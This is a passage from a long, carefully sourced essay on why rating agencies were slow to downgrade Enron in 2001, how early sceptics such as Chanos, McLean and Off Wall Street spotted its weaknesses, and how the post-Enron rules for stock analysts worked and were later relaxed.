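Lieberman's reply suggests that even an agency that knew the truth about Enron might have hesitated to publish a junk rating, because the rating could bankrupt the company by itself. If the agencies did hesitate in November 2001, more diligent analysts would not have been enough to produce a warning.

### What a junk rating would have set off

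Enron's best-known rating triggers covered about $4 billion of debt.

| Debt | Amount | Condition for repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Note behind the demand disclosed on 19 November | $690 million | S&P's rating falls to BBB- |
| Osprey | $2.4 billion | Rating falls to junk and the share price falls below a set level |
| Marlin | $915 million | Rating falls to junk and the share price falls below a set level |

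By 8 November the shares had lost more than 90% of their peak value, so the price conditions had probably been met. Only Enron's credit rating then kept it from becoming liable for $3.3 billion of the debt. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Credit Cliff Dynamic When Rating Agencies Pull the Trigger* gives a somewhat higher figure of $3.9 billion that Enron would have had to repay, refinance or put up cash for, on top of the $690 million note.

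Enron had no comparable sum in reserve. The three debts in the table came to a third more than its $3 billion bank credit line, which it had already drawn in full on 25 October. The Dynegy merger would not have covered the shortfall quickly either, because ChevronTexaco was to provide $1.5 billion at the outset and the other $1 billion only after the merger closed.

Trading partners could do even more damage than the triggers by refusing to deal with Enron, which is why Whalley saw no business for it below investment grade. Enron also expected a junk rating to end the merger. The junk ratings came on 28 November, and Enron filed for bankruptcy within four days. But the merger also collapsed on 28 November, so it is impossible to tell from the timing alone which did more harm.

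### Moody's reversal on 8 November

The January 2003 report by the staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs explains why Moody's voted to downgrade Enron to junk on the evening of 7 November and then changed its mind. On 5 or 6 November, the finance chiefs of Enron and Dynegy presented the planned merger to Moody's in confidence. Debra Perry, a senior managing director at Moody's, thought afterward that the combined company could have a "marginal" investment-grade rating. But the terms worried Moody's, because Dynegy could withdraw after a "material adverse change" at Enron, and a fall in Enron's credit rating could count as one. Moody's believed that Enron could not stay investment grade without the merger, so its committee voted for junk.

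Moody's reasoning was partly circular. It decided to downgrade Enron because it doubted the merger, and it doubted the merger partly because a downgrade would let Dynegy leave. It was nonetheless ready to publish the downgrade. When its analyst called Enron at about eight the next morning, Enron postponed the merger announcement it had planned for that day.

By 8:45, J.P. Morgan Chase's chief executive, William Harrison, and its vice chairman, James Lee, had phoned Perry to ask for a meeting. She told the staff that such senior bankers had never contacted her about another company's rating. After nine, Michael Carpenter, who ran Citigroup's corporate and investment bank, phoned Moody's chief executive, John Rutherfurd. Both banks had lent to Enron and were advising it on the merger, so they stood to lose a great deal if it failed.

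Carpenter warned that instability at Enron would disrupt the energy markets. Rutherfurd answered that he did not handle ratings and that the effect on markets was a matter for the government. If officials were worried, he said, they could organise a rescue, as they had for the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management.

The bankers and Moody's met at J.P. Morgan Chase's offices at one o'clock and talked for about three hours. Nobody from Enron attended, and Whalley later described the company as a "bystander". Before the meeting Harrison took Perry aside and warned her of systemic risk, the danger that Enron's failure would spread through the energy and financial markets. Perry gave much the same answer as Rutherfurd, that systemic risk was the government's problem and any official with concerns could contact Moody's.

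The discussion then turned to Moody's objections. J.P. Morgan Chase said it would put another $250 million into Enron, and Carpenter said Citigroup would consider a similar sum. Soon afterwards Dynegy agreed by phone to remove the withdrawal clauses that had worried Moody's and to raise the agreement's litigation thresholds. The committee met again that evening and decided that these changes showed enough commitment to the merger. On 9 November Moody's cut Enron only to Baa3.

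By evening the only definite offer of new money was $250 million. That was a quarter of the $1 billion that Enron's finance chief had raised as a possibility that morning, and about 6% of the debt covered by the triggers in the table. It could not have made Enron safe, and it mattered to Moody's mainly as a sign that the banks meant to complete the deal.

### The calls to officials

The bankers also called the government. William McDonough, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, heard from the head of the New York Stock Exchange at 9:38, from Harrison at 9:47 and from Carpenter at 10:08. McDonough did not recall anyone asking him to intervene. He told the staff he would have refused, because his bank had an unwritten policy of staying out of credit ratings.

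At about half past two Robert Rubin called Peter Fisher, an under secretary at the Treasury. Rubin had been Treasury secretary until July 1999 and now chaired Citigroup's executive committee. Both men remembered Rubin saying, before he made his suggestion, that it was probably a bad idea. Rubin remembered asking what Fisher thought of calling the agencies and asking them to wait while the banks decided about new capital. Fisher remembered a milder proposal, that he encourage the agencies to say what would prevent a downgrade before they went ahead with one. Fisher declined, and Rubin said that was probably the right decision.

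Fisher found the call unusual enough to write a memo to the Treasury's general counsel. According to the memo, Rubin also said that another public official had already refused to call the agency. Neither man could later say who that was. Lay himself had told Commerce Secretary Don Evans on 29 October that he would welcome any support with Moody's. The staff found no evidence that Evans acted on the request.

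All three agencies said that no official had called them about Enron. Fisher and McDonough had each concluded that its failure would not endanger the financial system, Fisher after speaking with Whalley about eight times and with people on Wall Street. Rubin and Carpenter acknowledged that their warnings about the energy markets rested on their own judgement, not on any analysis. (The general worry has some basis, as Bayes Business School's *Systemic Risk* describes later research in which downgrades from investment grade to junk were associated with the largest increases in risk across banks.) But neither Fisher nor McDonough could say what he would have done if he had shared the bankers' view.

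### What the staff's finding leaves open

The staff concluded that new information, not improper pressure, had changed Moody's decision. They also thought the warnings of market disruption had not swayed it. The sequence of events supports them. Moody's had objected to the merger terms before any banker called, and it relented only after Dynegy changed them. The Congressional Research Service found that the calls to officials had broken no law.

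However, the finding has limits. The evidence about what influenced the committee comes from Moody's, mainly from an interview with Perry almost a year later. The staff did not interview Harrison, Lee or anyone from ChevronTexaco, although J.P. Morgan Chase's lawyers confirmed the facts that concerned the bank. More importantly, the staff had set out to investigate outside pressure, but an analyst who knows that a downgrade may bankrupt a company can be reluctant to make it even if no one outside has pressed for a delay.

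The vote of 7 November is the best evidence that Moody's did not hold back for fear of causing the collapse. Its committee chose junk knowing that this could end the merger, and it planned to publish the next day. An agency that kept a rating high to avoid setting off triggers would also want to know which triggers existed, but the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs found that none of the three agencies had specifically asked Enron whether there were any besides those they knew about. They did not ask even after the $690 million demand took them by surprise.

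In December 2001, a few days after the bankruptcy, S&P published a commentary on the "credit cliff", its term for a company whose finances would worsen abruptly after a downgrade. The commentary used Enron as its main example, according to Jorion in *2008's new fad*. S&P explained that it typically did not count a company's triggers against its rating until the company was in trouble. "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense," it wrote, especially if doing so would set off the trigger. S&P presented this as a matter of logic, not mercy towards companies. But in practice, a company with dangerous triggers could have the same rating as a safer company without them.

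### How either rating can prove accurate

S&P was right that the logic is difficult, because a rating can change the risk of default it is meant to measure. Suppose an agency calls a company investment grade if its chance of default is under 5%, and the company has to refinance $1 billion of debt. With an investment-grade rating, the company can borrow at 6% and will owe $60 million in interest next year. There is a 2% chance that its cash flow will fall below that amount. With a junk rating, it has to pay 12%, or $120 million, and the chance that its cash flow will fall short is 30%.

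A company might have a 2% chance of default if the agency rates it investment grade and a 30% chance if the agency rates it junk. Out of a hundred such companies, two would default with the investment-grade rating and thirty with the junk rating. The agency's record would be accurate either way, even though the junk rating would have caused 28 of the thirty defaults.

This freedom exists only for companies in a middle range. If there were a 10% chance that cash flow would fall below $60 million, the company would be junk even at the lower interest rate, so an investment-grade rating would be wrong.

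Manso built a general model of this problem in a 2011 working paper, *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*, which the *Journal of Financial Economics* published in 2013. In the model, a company pays more interest as its rating falls, and its shareholders choose to default once cash flow drops to some level, D. The rating agency sets the cash-flow levels, H, at which the rating changes. It aims only for accuracy, so it chooses levels that make each grade match a fixed range of default probabilities over a given period.

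Each side's choice pushes the other's in the same direction. If the agency raises H, the company gets a lower rating for the same cash flow and pays more interest, so its shareholders give up sooner and D rises. A higher D makes default more likely, so the agency has to raise H to stay accurate. The two are in equilibrium when D is the shareholders' best response to H and H is the accurate response to D. There may be several such equilibria. Starting from the most lenient ratings leads to what Manso calls the soft equilibrium, and starting from the harshest leads to the tough one. Ratings are equally accurate in both, but the tough equilibrium has lower ratings and more defaults.

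In one numerical example, the company's cash flow tends to return to a normal level after good or bad years, and bankruptcy destroys 20% of its assets. The present value of the expected bankruptcy cost is close to zero in the soft equilibrium and about 10% of the company's assets in the tough one. If cash flow drifts at random instead of returning to a normal level, there is only one equilibrium, so the agency has no choice to make.

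In an unusual defence of issuer-pays, Manso concludes that an agency should care about whether a company survives as well as about accuracy, and that a small fee from the company would give it a reason to. An agency that loses a client's fees when the client goes bankrupt will prefer the higher of two accurate ratings. The fee has to be small compared with the value of the agency's reputation, or the agency may prefer ratings that are too high.

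In the model, an agency may also have to make a sudden, deep downgrade even if its ratings have been accurate all along. A small piece of bad news can make the soft equilibrium disappear, and the agency must then cut the rating by many notches at once. S&P's six-notch cut on 28 November could look like such a case.

### Was Enron in the middle range?

This explanation fits the facts poorly. In the model, the agency knows the company's cash flow, but Enron had disguised billions of dollars in loans as operating cash. Enron also kept a lenient, investment-grade rating for another twenty days after 8 November, and its position still got worse. S&P's cut to BBB- contributed by triggering the $690 million demand, but Enron's other debts were also larger than outsiders had realised. An investment-grade rating was therefore probably no longer accurate, even if the agencies treated the company gently.

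In Euromoney's *Investors turn cool on the rating game*, Clifford Griep, S&P's chief credit officer, confirmed that from 9 November Enron's investment-grade rating depended on the merger. If the agencies put the chance of completion at 90%, and Enron would soon go bankrupt without the merger, its lenders faced a 10% chance of default within months. By the default rates given to the Senate, even junk bonds rated BB take more than seven years to reach a 10% chance of default. This suggests that BBB- was accurate only if the agencies were almost certain the merger would go through, and Moody's had doubted it two days before.

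The agencies may have been that confident. They may also have given Enron the benefit of the doubt because a junk rating would have brought it down at once. It is unclear from the record which explanation is right, but reluctance is more plausible for S&P, which defended its approach in writing, than for Moody's, which had voted to downgrade Enron to junk. Manso also cites a 2010 study by Kraft which found that agencies were reluctant to downgrade borrowers with rating triggers in their debt contracts. In a 2002 survey by Moody's, 87.5% of companies said they had such triggers.

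Fear of causing the collapse can explain at most a few weeks of the delay, because the agencies thought Enron was sound until October 2001. The Senate staff thought the agencies should have cut Enron to junk well before 8 November.

### Other companies near the line

If agencies generally avoid pushing companies into junk, ratings should tend to stick at BBB- and then fall a long way. Johnson (2003) found some tendency of this kind in *An examination of rating agencies' actions around the investment-grade boundary*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City that appeared in a journal in 2004. One-day downgrades from BBB- covered more notches than those from neighbouring grades.

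Johnson gave two possible reasons. The agencies might tolerate a substantial risk of default before they downgrade a company from BBB-, so that the grade includes some companies that are already weak. Or a downgrade to junk might damage some companies so much that they then deserve an even lower rating. In the first case the agency would have waited too long, but in the second its ratings could have been right both before and after the downgrade.

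Johnson compared S&P's ratings with those of Egan-Jones to help decide between them, and Egan later cited the comparison to the Senate. S&P had moved towards ratings that Egan-Jones had given at least ten weeks earlier. According to the excerpts in Egan-Jones' *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*, Johnson inferred that S&P's large downgrades came after "a steady accumulation of bad news" and not immediately after a shock. Egan-Jones has an interest in quoting this, but the study came from a central bank. The study supports the view that S&P waited, but it cannot show whether S&P was afraid, generally preferred stable ratings or was slow to notice.

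Late downgrades continued after Enron. IR Impact's *Rating credit ratings* (2003) reports that steep cuts without warning upset investors and companies, such as Moody's five-notch downgrade of the energy company El Paso in a single day. Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2022) found that ratings were still slow to adjust for the riskier companies in the BBB category, many of which fell to junk when the Covid-19 pandemic began.

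### The case for stable ratings

Agencies have a legitimate reason to wait before downgrading. S&P told the U.S. Senate that a rating is an opinion about a company's creditworthiness over the medium to long term. On that view, a rating should not change with every piece of news, particularly when it is just above junk, where a cut forces some funds to sell. If Moody's had cut Enron to junk on 8 November and the merger had somehow survived, those funds would have sold at a low price and perhaps had to buy back at a higher one. Moody's considers such reversals especially damaging to investors.

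Löffler (2011), in *Can Market Discipline Work in the Case of Rating Agencies?*, found that Moody's share price fell noticeably when it reversed a rating, but did not fall consistently when a highly rated company defaulted. This gave Moody's more reason to fear a false alarm than a missed failure, which could encourage an agency to delay a downgrade even if it felt no concern for the company.

The case for waiting is stronger the more harm a downgrade does by itself. In *Rating-Based Investment Practices and Bond Market Segmentation*, Chen, Lookman and colleagues (2014) studied what happened in 2005 when the bank Lehman Brothers redefined its bond indices. The change moved some bonds from junk to investment grade without any change in the companies or in the bonds' regulatory status. Yields on those bonds fell by an extra 0.21 percentage points. On $1 billion of debt, that is worth $2.1 million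 a year to the borrower, which helps but rarely determines whether a company goes bankrupt.

*Is There a Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Credit Rating* used the three agencies' ratings from 1990 to 2011 and found that some downgrades did make a company's troubles worse. A monitoring group at the SEC (2020) was more sceptical, arguing that downgrades generally come after borrowing costs have risen and are unlikely to be the main cause of the rise. Both can be right, because a downgrade may do little harm to most companies but ruin one with large triggers. Enron was vulnerable largely because of contracts it had signed.

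### Who paid for the delay

Investors who bought Enron shares at the closing price on 8 November had lost nearly 90% of their money by 28 November. According to Macey, Enron's bonds also lost 59% of their price in the two weeks before the downgrade to junk.

Much of this was a transfer between investors, since those who sold in November avoided losses that fell on the people who bought from them. An earlier downgrade would have left more of the loss with people who already owned Enron's securities and had accepted that risk when they bought. The delay shifted that part of the loss to buyers who might have stayed away if they had known how close Moody's had come to rating the debt junk.

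A successful merger could have justified that risk, since it would have spared lenders, employees and shareholders a bankruptcy. But the people who would gain from waiting were much better placed to make their case than the people who would lose. On 8 November Moody's heard from Enron, its two main banks, Dynegy and ChevronTexaco. The investors who bought Enron's bonds the following week did not know there was a decision to argue about.

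## Who saw the trouble in time, and how?

A few outsiders had begun betting against Enron a year before Moody's met the bankers. Most of what worried them was in Enron's published accounts. They had no private briefings from the company and no power to demand documents.

### Chanos and the 7% return

On 20 September 2000 the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* published an article by Jonathan Weil on how energy traders calculated their profits. A friend mentioned it to James Chanos, who ran Kynikos Associates, a New York investment firm with seven investment professionals and more than $1 billion under management. Kynikos specialised in short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price.

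Weil had written about an accounting method that let a company book the whole expected profit on a long contract at the start. Suppose a trading company signs a ten-year contract and expects to earn $10 million a year from it. At a discount rate of 8%, those profits are worth about $67 million today, and the company reports that full amount immediately, before most of the cash arrives. If the contract turns out to earn only $6 million a year, the company has overstated its profit by about $27 million. Chanos had seen companies cover such shortfalls by signing new and bigger deals, as he explained in the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Lessons Learned from Enron's Collapse* (2002).

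Chanos then read Enron's annual report for 1999. Even with this generous method, Enron earned only about 7% before tax on the capital that lenders and shareholders had supplied. He estimated that this capital cost Enron more than 7%, and probably closer to 9%. This shortfall was the core of his case, and he began selling the shares short in November 2000.

Chanos had other reasons for doubt. Senior executives were selling a lot of their own shares. He read the footnotes on related-party transactions repeatedly and could not work out how they affected Enron's finances. Enron was also telling analysts that its new business of trading network capacity could be worth $20 to $30 a share. Chanos was already betting against telecommunications companies because the industry had built far too much capacity and its share prices had collapsed, so he could test that claim without relying on Enron's own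 figures.

### McLean's question

According to Sherman's *Enron: Uncovering the Uncovered Story* (2002), Chanos tipped off Bethany McLean, a reporter at *Fortune*, in February 2001. In her article *Is Enron Overpriced?* (2001), published on 5 March, McLean asked how Enron made its money. The rating analysts she called could not tell her. S&P's Shipman joked that she should let him know if she found out, and Fitch's Pellecchia replied, "Do you have a year?" Both agencies rated Enron BBB+ at the time.

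McLean pointed out that Enron's shares traded at about 55 times its earnings over the previous 12 months. Shares in Goldman Sachs, a trading firm whose business was also opaque, traded at 17 times earnings. In the first nine months of 2000, Enron's operations had produced only $100 million in cash, and this would have been negative without $410 million in tax breaks. Over the same period, its debt had risen by $3.9 billion, to $13 billion.

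Skilling told McLean that Enron's full-year results would show cash flow up dramatically and debt "way down." They did, but Enron had used prepays, which were loans disguised as gas trades, to inflate its reported cash flow and keep $4 billion out of its reported debt. McLean's criticism was sound, but an investor who trusted the audited accounts would have had good reason to think Enron had answered it.

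Enron also tried to stop the article. *Why Enron Went Bust* (McLean, 2001) recounts that Skilling called McLean's questions unethical and hung up. Fastow and two colleagues flew to New York to meet the magazine's staff. When McLean asked about the partnerships, Fastow said the details were confidential and did not mention that he ran the partnerships.

### Off Wall Street's valuation

The Off Wall Street Consulting Group, a small independent research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the most detailed early case against Enron's shares. On 6 May 2001, when the shares were trading near $60, it called them "extremely overvalued", valued them at $30 and told its clients to sell. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs summarises the firm's argument.

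Off Wall Street started with Enron's trading margin, the profit left from each dollar of sales. Energy markets were becoming more liquid and less volatile, so each trade earned less. Revenue kept growing, but trading profit was shrinking. McLean later reported that Enron's overall operating margin fell from around 5% in early 2000 to under 2% a year later. At 2%, a company needs two and a half times the revenue to make the same profit as at 5%. Investors had priced Enron's shares for rapid profit growth, which was hard to reconcile with margins falling that fast.

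Off Wall Street then asked how Enron had nevertheless kept beating analysts' forecasts. In the previous quarter, Enron had beaten them only because it sold unused optical cable to a related party, which added 4 cents a share to earnings. The firm also noted that Fastow headed one of the entities Enron was trading with, which S&P's analysts had missed because they didn't read the proxy statement. Off Wall Street inferred that Enron was turning to such deals more often as ordinary profits became harder to find. In a second report, on 15 August, it added that Enron was counting money from asset sales as income in its trading division and would not reveal how much.

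Enron's managers seem to have taken the May report seriously. *Report on Enron tactics allegedly worried CEOs* (Farrell, 2006) says that Kevin Hannon, a former executive, testified in 2006 that Skilling reacted by saying "They're on to us". According to a news report quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *They're onto Us*, another executive told the meeting the criticisms were mostly valid. Hannon had pleaded guilty to conspiracy and was cooperating with prosecutors, so he had an interest in helping their case.

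According to the Texas Observer (2002), analysts at the research firm John S. Herold estimated that Enron's trading margin had fallen from 6.5% in 1995 to 2.7% in 2000 and that its shares were worth no more than $53.20 each. Six independent newsletters advised selling the stock before November 2001, three of them by March or April.

### What the bulls did with the same facts

Many of Enron's admirers had noticed how little information they had about the company. David Fleischer of Goldman Sachs, who strongly recommended the shares, told McLean that analysis was very difficult "with as little information as we have". Analysts at Bear Stearns warned in January 2001 that a useful forecasting model of Enron might become "virtually impossible", but still rated the shares "attractive" at $79.75, as CFA Institute's *Enron Revisited* (2015) recounts.

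Analysts also disagreed about Enron's profits from asset sales. Enron booked $756 million in gains from selling assets and investments in 1999, up from $136 million two years earlier. An analyst at UBS Warburg praised this as "an enormous earnings vehicle" that Enron could call on when it needed to. Andre Meade of Commerzbank, who rated the shares a hold, worried that Enron was selling off its assets and presenting the proceeds as regular income. Both analysts understood that Enron could choose when to report these profits, but only Meade treated that as a reason to trust them less.

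Launer and Niles heard the sceptics' case directly when they met Chanos in early 2001. According to Chanos, one of the analysts he saw conceded that Enron's profits were a "black box" but asked who he was to argue as long as the company delivered. Launer and Niles told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that they had relied on the strength of Enron's core business.

Launer also knew Off Wall Street's arguments, because institutional investors had brought them to him. He testified that he made a practice of not using other firms' research and had found the objections "relatively easy to answer". The most important objection was that Enron's returns were low. Skilling and Fastow had told analysts that old investments in foreign pipelines and power plants were the cause, and that the newer businesses earned far more. This was plausible, since projects in India and Brazil had gone badly.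 But Enron refused to publish the return on its trading business, so Launer could not confirm the explanation.

### Incentives, access and method

The sceptics had less access than the rating agencies but were freer to act on their doubts. Off Wall Street, the newsletters and Chanos did not depend on Enron for business, unlike the banks that employed most of the analysts. McLean's employer, *Fortune*, was better placed than most to resist a complaint. It published her article even after Lay phoned the managing editor to object that she was relying on someone who would profit if the shares fell.

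Lay had a point about Chanos, whose bias was the reverse of a bank analyst's. A short seller makes money when others come to share his low opinion of a company, so he has reason to exaggerate. But he also loses money when he is wrong. Enron's shares stayed between about $70 and $80 from November 2000 to February 2001, and if they had doubled, Kynikos would have lost as much as it had received for selling them. McLean's readers could also check her figures against Enron's filings, regardless of who had first pointed her to them.

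Chanos could also choose his targets. When he could not understand a company, he could leave it alone if it looked profitable or bet against it if it looked weak and expensive. Shipman and Pellecchia had to keep a rating on Enron unless their agencies withdrew it, and an analyst who covers an industry can hardly ignore its largest company. This made it harder for raters and analysts to treat missing information as decisive, but they could still have lowered their opinion of Enron because of it, as Chanos did.

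The sceptics' warnings were no more independent of one another than the nineteen approvals were. Weil's article led Chanos to Enron, and Chanos led McLean to it. The three warnings therefore deserve less weight than three separate discoveries would, though Chanos and McLean each added evidence of their own.

### How much of this is hindsight?

None of these sceptics is known to have predicted that Enron would go bankrupt in 2001. McLean said five years later that "I would have never believed it" if someone had told her Enron would go under by the end of that year (Talking Biz News, *Fortune's Bethany McLean talks to media about her role in Enron scandal*, 2006). The Herold analysts called Enron's shares too expensive, but in the same report they called the company a "premier energy trader".

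A company's shares can be overvalued even when its debt is safe. Off Wall Street's valuation of $30 a share still made Enron's equity worth about $22 billion, based on the 725 million shares that Niles and colleagues counted. Lenders are paid before shareholders, so a rating agency could have accepted that valuation and kept Enron at investment grade. McLean's figures on Enron's cash and debt should have worried the agencies more, because they concerned its ability to repay its debts.

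Overvaluation does not prove fraud, as Scott Budde, who worked on share analysis at the pension manager TIAA-CREF, told the Senate committee's staff. In his written testimony, Chanos gave Enron as an example of a company that had overstated its earnings, and listed outright fraud as a separate category. He did not mention the prepays. In late December 2001, McLean wrote that outsiders still did not know what had gone wrong.

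By the end of September 2001, before the *Wall Street Journal* exposed Fastow's partnerships, the shares had fallen to about $25, below Off Wall Street's May valuation of $30. Anyone still relying on that valuation would have concluded that Enron was slightly undervalued. Chanos avoided that mistake by continuing to revise his view. He had increased his bet against Enron in August, when Skilling resigned without a convincing explanation.

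Some of the evidence produced after the bankruptcy is weaker than it looks. Schilit, the head of an independent research firm, spent an hour with Enron's filings the night before he testified in February 2002 and found "three pages of warnings", including references to non-cash sales and $1 billion of related-party revenue. He had not covered Enron before it failed, and by 2002 he knew what kind of trouble to look for. His review shows that the warnings were in the filings, but not that he would have given them the same weight a year earlier.

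The newsletter count has a similar weakness. Forbes.com published it five days after the bankruptcy, and a newsletter that first said "sell" at the end of October, when the shares were already below $14, would have counted as a success. Off Wall Street's report is better evidence because it set out its reasons in May, when most analysts disagreed.

### Who usually reveals fraud?

The best evidence beyond Enron comes from Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*. They took 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States from 1996 to 2004 and kept those against large domestic companies, excluding suits that courts had dismissed or that looked frivolous. That left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron's. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first brought it to light. Managers or directors did so in 64 cases. The table covers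 the other 152, and its last column gives more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 6.6% | 5.7% |
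| Clients or competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Lenders revealed none of the frauds in the study, which has no category for rating agencies. The study credits Weil's article in the *Journal*'s Texas edition with exposing Enron because it sought to identify whoever had started the chain of events.

Chanos told the House that short sellers or journalists had exposed almost every major fraud of the previous ten years, and that he could not think of one uncovered by an analyst at a big brokerage or an outside auditor. The table does not support so strong a claim. Analysts and auditors account for 24% of the cases and short sellers and the media for 28%, although some of these cases came after he spoke.

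The figure for short sellers is also the least certain. Only five cases openly traced back to them. The researchers added another 17 because bets against the company had risen unusually far in the three months before the news. Such a rise suggests that some traders expected trouble, but someone else may have exposed it.

The study also doesn't show how often short sellers are right, because it starts from companies already accused of fraud. Suppose ten of 1,000 companies are frauds, and short sellers target eight of them along with 50 honest companies. They would have caught 80% of the frauds, but 50 of their 58 targets would be honest. Some of those 50 bets could still make money, since an honest company's shares can be overpriced, but a rating agency that cut all 58 companies to junk would do a lot of needless damage.

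Dyck and colleagues found that people with inside information were about 15 percentage points more likely to reveal a fraud. When the researchers gave more weight to the largest cases, that advantage was no longer statistically detectable. This fits Enron, where private access helped the rating agencies little and a reporter started with the company's public accounts.

Incentives to speak up were mostly weak. Half the auditors who exposed a client lost the account within about a year, compared with 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came out through other outsiders. Analysts who exposed a fraud were no more likely to be promoted than others covering the same company. Journalists did better. Of the 17 whose careers the researchers followed, three had moved to a better job a year later and none to a worse one, though that is a very small group.

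Employees who revealed fraud often suffered most for it. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, forced out or given very different duties. In health care, however, a federal law can give them 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in others. Dyck and colleagues proposed extending such rewards to corporate fraud in general.

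## What did the reforms change, and did they work?

Congress adopted a version of that proposal in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which offers people who report securities fraud a share of the penalties the SEC collects. Most other reforms after Enron were meant to remove the reasons analysts and rating agencies might have for keeping quiet, or to make investors less dependent on them. The rules for analysts came first, and researchers have measured their effects more closely.

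### Four measures for analysts

On 9 July 2002, the New York Stock Exchange and the NASD, an industry body that policed almost every American brokerage, brought in new rules (Madureira, 2004, *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations*). Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act later that month. Regulators then reached the Global Research Analyst Settlement with the largest banks.

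| Measure | Who it bound | Main requirements | Incentive it addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rules, 2002 | Nearly all brokerages | No pay tied to particular banking deals; companies may check draft reports only for factual errors; reports must define their ratings and give the firm's percentages of buys, holds and sells | Rewards for helping with deals; pressure from companies before publication |
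| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 501 | Nearly all brokerages, through further rules | Limits on bankers' power to supervise analysts or judge their pay; no retaliation by bankers over unfavourable research | Fear of the bank's own dealmakers |
| Regulation AC, 2003 | Individual analysts | Analysts certify that a report gives their own views and disclose any pay for specific recommendations | Praising shares they privately disliked, as Merrill's internet analysts had |
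| Global Settlement, 2003 | Ten large banks, later twelve | Research physically separate from banking, with its own lawyers; a chaperone for any contact between the two | The same pressures, with a much higher cost for giving in to them |

The settlement covered Merrill Lynch and the employers of all four analysts who had testified about Enron. The first ten banks to settle paid $1.4 billion in total. Each also signed a detailed account of its past violations, which regulators could use against it if it broke the rules again.

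All four measures applied to brokers and their staff, but not to the companies they covered. A company in Enron's position could still give its business to banks that recommended its shares, or stop returning calls from analysts who criticized it.

### Did the bias shrink?

The share of "buy" recommendations fell after the reforms. Hedge Fund Alpha quotes figures from a 2006 study by Brad Barber and colleagues, in which buys fell from 60% to 45% in the second half of 2002 and sells rose from 5% to 14%. Some of this change came from analysts relabelling "holds" that had really meant "sell". Madureira found that investors stopped reading "hold" as "sell" at the ten banks in the settlement once analysts there began to write "sell" when they meant it. Smaller firms still seemed to disguise their sells as holds.

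A better test is whether banks still favoured their own clients. According to Madureira, before the new rules the odds that a new recommendation would be positive were 50% higher if the analyst's firm had underwritten the company's shares. For example, if a non-client had a two-thirds chance of a positive rating, a client had a three-quarters chance. By the end of 2003 this advantage had largely disappeared.

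Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, confirmed that a banking relationship no longer made a positive rating more likely, but analysts were still reluctant to give their bank's clients a negative one. The study also found that recommendations had become less informative overall. Positive ratings had become rarer and more informative, while holds and sells had become more common and less informative. Madureira's earlier paper had found no such overall decline.

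This evidence doesn't separate the effect of the settlement from that of the exchange rules, which took effect at about the same time. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque 2017) summarises a study by Larocque, Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller that compared the twelve banks in the settlement with other banks subject to the same exchange rules. They measured each recommendation from 1998 to 2009 against the median recommendation for the same company, and tested whether analysts were more generous when their own bank had sold the company's shares or bonds or advised it on a merger. This extra generosity fell by as much as 81% at the settlement banks but remained strong at the others.

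This is good evidence that general rules did little without punishment and strict separation. However, the twelve banks in the settlement were also the best known, so bad publicity may have changed their behaviour as much as the settlement's terms did. At these banks, only analysts hired before the settlement still showed bias, and that bias had disappeared by the end of the period. At the other banks, analysts hired before and after it still favoured clients.

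The rule that firms must publish their percentages of buys, holds and sells may also have helped investors by showing them how often a firm says "buy", which they can use to judge how much a new "buy" is worth. The University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* takes its title from the main result of a study of 438,000 recommendations.

### The settlement ends

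The settlement no longer binds the banks. They asked a federal court in New York to cancel its remaining terms, and the SEC agreed on 5 December 2025, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). NYU's securities enforcement database shows that a judge granted Morgan Stanley's request eleven days later. Robert Cook, chief executive of the NASD's successor, FINRA, wrote that the court has approved the changes. His *Time to Move On* sets out the case for ending the settlement.

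Analysts now work under FINRA's Rule 2241, which dates from 2015 and applies to more than 250 firms besides those in the settlement. Bankers may not see draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, and analysts may not solicit banking business. The main loss is the requirement that a chaperone sit in on conversations between analysts and bankers. Firms must keep research and banking apart, but they can decide for themselves when a chaperone is needed.

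Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected that this would let bankers corrupt research again. Cook replied by citing a 2014 share offering in which analysts broke the ban on soliciting business. Some worked for banks in the settlement and others did not, and FINRA punished both groups under its general rules. The example shows the settlement did not prevent every violation, but one offering is weak evidence of how analysts usually behave, and FINRA has an interest in defending its own rules. The study by Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller gives Levitt some support, because general rules had little effect on banks outside the settlement up to 2009. It cannot resolve the dispute, since it ends six years before Rule 2241 began.

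In *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement*, Lofchie reports that two SEC directors called the current rules "broader in scope" than the settlement. He would go further and loosen the rules on analysts' pay, because he thinks they discourage banks from producing research at all.

Analysts still rarely issue sell ratings. In *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies*, Butters (2026) counted 12,840 ratings in June 2026, of which 59.4% were buys, 35.7% holds and 4.9% sells. Since at least 2010, only May 2026 had ended with a higher share of buys. Before Enron fell, about two-thirds of recommendations were buys and fewer than 2% were sells. The two counts cover different sets of companies, but the change looks modest. At the June 2026 rate, a company with fifteen analysts would have fewer than one sell rating on average.

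### The agencies between Enron and 2008

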